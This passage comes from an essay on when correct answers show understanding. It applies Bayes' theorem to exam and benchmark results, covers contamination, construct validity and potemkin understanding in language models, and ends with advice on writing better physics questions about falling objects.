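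The most important claim, that people recognise impossible events far better than models do, also rests on old evidence. The vision-language models in that comparison came out in 2025 or earlier. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 are the newest models in any of these studies, but the test they took has no human scores. It is fair to say that the vision-language models of 2025 could state physical laws much better than they could apply them to a video, but whether this is still true in late 2026 is unknown. On the written trick questions of SimpleBench, the best models went from far below the human average to just above it in about two years.

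## When does a correct answer count as evidence of understanding?

Someone who has no idea which of two video clips is impossible will pick the right one half the time, so one correct choice shows very little. In this test, as in any exam, a correct answer is evidence of understanding only to the degree that it is more likely to come from someone who understands than from someone who doesn't.

Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, makes this exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes how the theorem ties the support that evidence gives a hypothesis to how likely the hypothesis makes that evidence. If U means that the examinee understands and C that the answer is correct, then

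P(U | C) = P(C | U) P(U) / [P(C | U) P(U) + P(C | not U) P(not U)]

where P(U) is the probability of understanding before anyone sees the answer and P(U | C) is the probability afterwards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a student understands Newton's third law. A student who understands it gets a certain question right 90 percent of the time, and one who doesn't gets it right 20 percent of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five options. After a correct answer, the probability that the student understands is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82. Now suppose that many students have memorised the answer, so that those who don't understand the law get it right 80 percent of the time. The probability after a correct answer is then 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 0.53, so the teacher has learned almost nothing about whether the student understands.

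The two cases differ only in how often people without understanding succeed. The Force Concept Inventory question about a car pushing a truck at constant speed resembles the second case, because students can choose the right answer by misapplying a rule about balanced forces.

### When many correct answers add little

If each answer were independent evidence, ten correct ones would settle the matter. Each would multiply the odds of understanding by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and ten would multiply them by more than three million. But one cause can produce all ten. Suppose that one examinee in ten has seen the test and learned every answer, whether or not they understand the subject. With the other invented numbers unchanged, these are the probabilities that someone with a perfect score understands:

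| Number of questions, all answered correctly | Nobody has seen the test | One in ten has seen it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 10 | more than 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 30 | more than 0.99 | 0.58 |

In the last column, a longer perfect run eventually counts against understanding. Students who understand but haven't seen the test slip on one question in ten, so only 4 percent of them would get all 30 right, whereas everyone who has learned the answers would get full marks. This is why full marks from otherwise weak students in Hull's online course looked suspicious. A perfect score could not raise the probability that a student understands above 0.91 on a test of any length, since at least a tenth of those who don't understand would get one too.

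*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares a model tested on material from its training data to a student who received the questions before the exam. Using several benchmarks doesn't necessarily help, because shared data can make apparently independent results depend on each other, as Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*.

Further correct answers also add little if the same rival explanation fits them all. Reynolds borrows an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits both the hypothesis that emeralds are green and the hypothesis that they are "grue", which means green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Examining more emeralds before that date can't show which hypothesis is right. Similarly, a thousand problems about falling in a vacuum can't distinguish a student who knows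 that objects fall together without air from one who thinks they always do, but one problem about dropping a tennis ball and a steel ball from a tall building can.

Asking more questions helps most when only a grasp of the rule would produce a full set of correct answers. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests language models on puzzles that require inferring a rule, for example about which shape is above another, and applying it to ten new cases. The open model Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one case for 93 percent of the rules but all ten for only 23 percent. It averaged between 61 and 66 percent overall. If it had been equally likely to solve every case, it would have solved all ten for about 1 percent of the rules. It had therefore probably mastered some of the rules, but a single correct answer couldn't show which.

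### Tests made for people

Researchers judge a test's construct validity, or whether it measures what it is meant to, partly by how its scores correlate with scores on other tests. The correlation should be stronger with tests of the same ability (convergent validity) than with tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) credits both ideas to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. By this standard, the eight benchmarks examined in the NewtPhys paper look more like tests of spatial relations than of mechanics.

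For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. Only 53 percent of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. About 38 percent of the benchmarks took questions from human exams or other existing sources, which can mislead in small ways. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score on it doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

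A larger problem is the one Davis raised, that exams skip what everybody knows. Skipping it is safe only if all examinees find roughly the same things easy and hard. A common formula in educational testing, the Rasch model, builds in that assumption:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is the person's ability and β is the question's difficulty. Someone with an even chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 2 has an ability of 2, and so has a 98 percent chance on a question of difficulty −2. An examiner who sees a correct answer to the hard question can assume the examinee would get the easy one right, but only if each question is as difficult for this examinee as for everyone else.

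The questions that students find hard are often not the ones that language models find hard. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared the two for 21 models on questions from the American medical licensing exam, the SAT and a Cambridge English reading test. The rank correlations ran from 0.13 for medicine to 0.39 for SAT mathematics, where 1 would mean the same order. More than 90 percent of the models solved 70 percent of the medical questions that students found hardest. *Investigating Human--AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) reports that arithmetic puzzles were the hardest kind for people and the easiest for every model, with difficulty measured by how long people took and how much reasoning text the models wrote.

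The low correlations partly reflect how easy the exams were for the models, since questions can barely be ranked by difficulty when nearly every model gets nearly everything right. The same study also contains evidence for trusting exams. Of the questions that students found easiest, at most 1.3 percent were ones that most models got wrong, so on these exams success on hard questions did go with success on easy ones. But even the easiest SAT question is one that somebody thought worth asking, so the results don't cover things that seem too obvious to ask, such as whether a watermelon folds or whether a car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

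### Potemkin understanding

Examinees can also define a concept perfectly and still fail to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call this "potemkin understanding" when a machine does it, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They argue that exams work on people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake.

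They write f for an examinee's interpretation of a concept, which sorts every possible example into valid or invalid, and f* for the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might hold,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

A person who gets the keystone right understands the whole concept, but a machine might get it right with a wrong interpretation that no person would hold. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for machines only if machines misunderstand things as people do. This condition is stronger than the argument requires. Machines could have misunderstandings of their own, and the exam would still work as long as every one of them led to a wrong answer on the keystone.

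In one experiment, seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94 percent of the definitions were correct. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40 percent of the time both at writing examples and at editing them. The reported failure rate for recognising examples was 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1, so the models were wrong about 28 percent of the time. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it and then acknowledged that they didn't rhyme.

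The researchers also asked each model to judge examples it had produced. The models contradicted themselves in about 11 percent of cases on average, but GPT-4o did so in 32 percent and the reasoning model o3-mini in under 2 percent. This wide range among models released in 2025 or earlier suggests that the problem is not a fixed feature of language models.

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study had no human comparison group. The researchers argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the errors they saw, but this is a judgement about examples, not a measurement. The post also calls the psychology data odd because it came from 40 responses on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The post halves all three failure rates to undo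 the researchers' scaling, which is a mistake because they had scaled only the rate for recognising examples.

Evidence from physics education supports the first objection. The Maryland students with perfect scores on the third-law questions failed to apply the law to a new problem about as often as the models failed to use their concepts, although the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Mancoridis and colleagues are therefore right that a good definition is weak evidence that a machine can use a concept, but they underestimate how often the same is true of people.

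### What understanding might be

Applying Bayes' theorem requires a hypothesis, and people disagree about what the hypothesis "this examinee understands falling objects" means. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, illustrate the disagreement with two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of measurements, and the other calculates d = ½gt². On one test, the table is right 83 percent of the time and the formula only 76 percent, because the formula ignores air resistance.

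Whitaker's 5-pound ball shows how this could happen. It falls about 42 metres in 3 seconds. A table with an entry for 3 seconds gives that figure, while the formula gives 44. At 3.5 seconds the formula gives 60 metres, only about 4 too many, but a table with no entry for that time gives no answer.

One position is that the table understands falling better because it scored higher. This view, which has roots in behaviourism, equates understanding with performance. Its supporters argue that a score is public and checkable, and that nobody has ever observed understanding apart from what someone does. If two systems behaved alike in every circumstance, any further difference between them would not matter to anyone who relied on them. The philosopher Ned Block replied by imagining a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every response. Most people feel that such a machine has no intelligence,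 however well it talks. A more practical difficulty is that the view implies a student who has memorised a leaked answer key understands physics.

A second position treats understanding as an ability that extends beyond the questions anyone has asked. The philosopher Henk de Regt proposed that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Ellen, the Berkeley student who saw at once that the ball thrown downwards lands first, met that standard for that problem. Liza wrote out the equations, which didn't show whether she could meet it too.

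De Regt helped turn this idea into a proposed test. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) suggest three levels of question. For a weight on a spring, an examiner might first ask for facts, such as what determines how fast it bounces, then ask why, and then ask what would happen if the spring were stiffer or if it broke. Barman and colleagues argue that teachers already judge people this way without inspecting anyone's brain, so it would be arbitrary to demand more of a machine.

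Deciding which ability a set of answers reveals is difficult. A system that accurately predicts how objects fall in a vacuum might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized ones in a vacuum. Chen and colleagues note that any choice between such descriptions goes beyond what the test measured. Supporters can reply that every inference from a sample does this, and that more varied questions narrow the possibilities.

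The third position is that understanding something means having an inner model of it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, requires an internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing it represents and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks today's AI systems often meet this standard, though in a "fractured" form that does little to unify their knowledge. This account is attractive because it explains why the formula should be trusted at 3.5 seconds. The formula contains the relationship between time and distance, of which the table lists only some results.

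However, evidence about inner models is hard to interpret. Chen and colleagues describe a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although its predictions implied a street map with impossible layouts. Qwen3-VL often failed to use its information about block towers, and an inner model that a system often fails to use seems to be weak evidence of understanding. We would hesitate to say that a student understands gravity if a brain scan found Newton's law but the student kept misapplying it.

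In practice, the second and third positions lead to similar tests. A table covering 100 values each of mass, size, shape, height and air density would need ten billion entries, so a system that handles arbitrary new cases almost certainly contains something more like the formula. Some philosophers add that understanding requires conscious experience or a history of contact with the real thing. No exam question can test for conscious experience, and finding out a system's history requires looking at how people built it.

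### False answers that earn the mark

Whitaker's question about the two balls on the roof creates an awkward case, because the false answer ("same time") earns the mark and the true one ("heavier first") loses it. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 100 people take the test:

| What they think | Answer "same time" | Answer "heavier first" |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier things fall much faster | 0 | 50 |
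| Everything falls together, even in air | 40 | 0 |
| Air makes a small difference | 5 | 5 |

Only the ten people in the last row understand the situation, and half of them guess that the examiner wants them to ignore the air. Of the 45 people who earn the mark, 11 percent understand the situation, compared with 9 percent of the 55 who lose it. The question distinguishes between two wrong beliefs, but it barely helps identify the people who understand.

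The keyed answer shows that the student knows the rule for a vacuum, or knows which answer examiners expect. It doesn't show that the student knows when the rule applies, which is where Potvin's teachers went wrong. A student could give the true answer because they know about drag or because they believe that heavy things fall much faster, and the marker can't tell which unless the student gives a reason. Similarly, the marker can't tell whether a child who writes that nobody can predict the temperature next Wednesday has thought about the weather or given up.

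Someone can give a false, idealised answer and still understand the physics. De Regt argues that if understanding required true theories, much of science would provide no understanding, since physicists routinely use frictionless planes and massless strings. Other philosophers reply that the false part of an idealisation doesn't contribute to the understanding. Both sides can accept a student's answer that two dropped objects land "at the same time, if we ignore the air", which is true, earns the mark and shows that the student knows when it holds.

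### Writing a better question

A correct answer is better evidence of understanding if people who understand are more likely to give it, or if people who don't are less likely to. Stating the examiner's assumptions makes people who understand more likely to answer correctly. But in a question about falling balls, "ignore the air" also reveals that air might matter, so the question can't test whether the examinee would have thought of it. Describing the situation fully, including the height, the sizes of the balls and the presence of air, lets the examinee decide whether the air matters.

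A test should include both questions whose answers contradict intuition and questions whose answers contradict the textbook's simplified rule. If it contains only the first kind, as concept inventories mostly do, an examinee can do well by rejecting whatever feels natural. Davis paired the watermelon questions for a similar reason.

Changing a problem's conditions identifies examinees who have learned an answer without the reasons for it. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested language models by altering the rules of arithmetic, and reports that they reverted to ordinary arithmetic more often than chance would explain, even after seeing examples of the new rules. In physics, moving the problem to the Moon or under water is usually better than inventing a law, because an examinee may have good reason to distrust an invented law.

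Asking for reasons helps identify lucky guesses. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends evaluating how a model reaches its answer, since memorisation can also produce a correct answer. But an examinee can memorise a reason too, and a model's written explanation may not describe how it arrived at the answer. It is harder to fake the answer to a follow-up question when that answer depends on the stated reason.

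Finally, the examinee should not have seen the question before. Barman and colleagues advise keeping answers off the internet. Bean and colleagues suggest including variations of the same question, because models can be sensitive to wording in ways that human exams don't test.

Whitaker's question could then read: "Two balls, each 20 centimetres across, weigh 5 and 50 pounds. Someone drops them together from a roof 30 metres up on a calm day. Which lands first, and roughly how far above the ground is the other at that moment? What would happen on the Moon, and why?" The heavier ball lands first, with the lighter one about a metre up, and on the Moon they land together after about 6 seconds. Someone who believes that heavy things fall much faster will get the distance and the Moon wrong, while a person who thinks everything falls together will get the first part wrong.

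This version is harder, so some people who understand will fail it. Suppose 70 percent of people who understand get everything right, compared with 5 percent of those who don't. If the odds were even beforehand, a fully correct answer raises the probability of understanding to 0.93, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary question at the start. A wrong answer lowers it only to 0.24, compared with 0.11 for the ordinary question. An examiner who also wants to find out who doesn't understand needs some easier questions.
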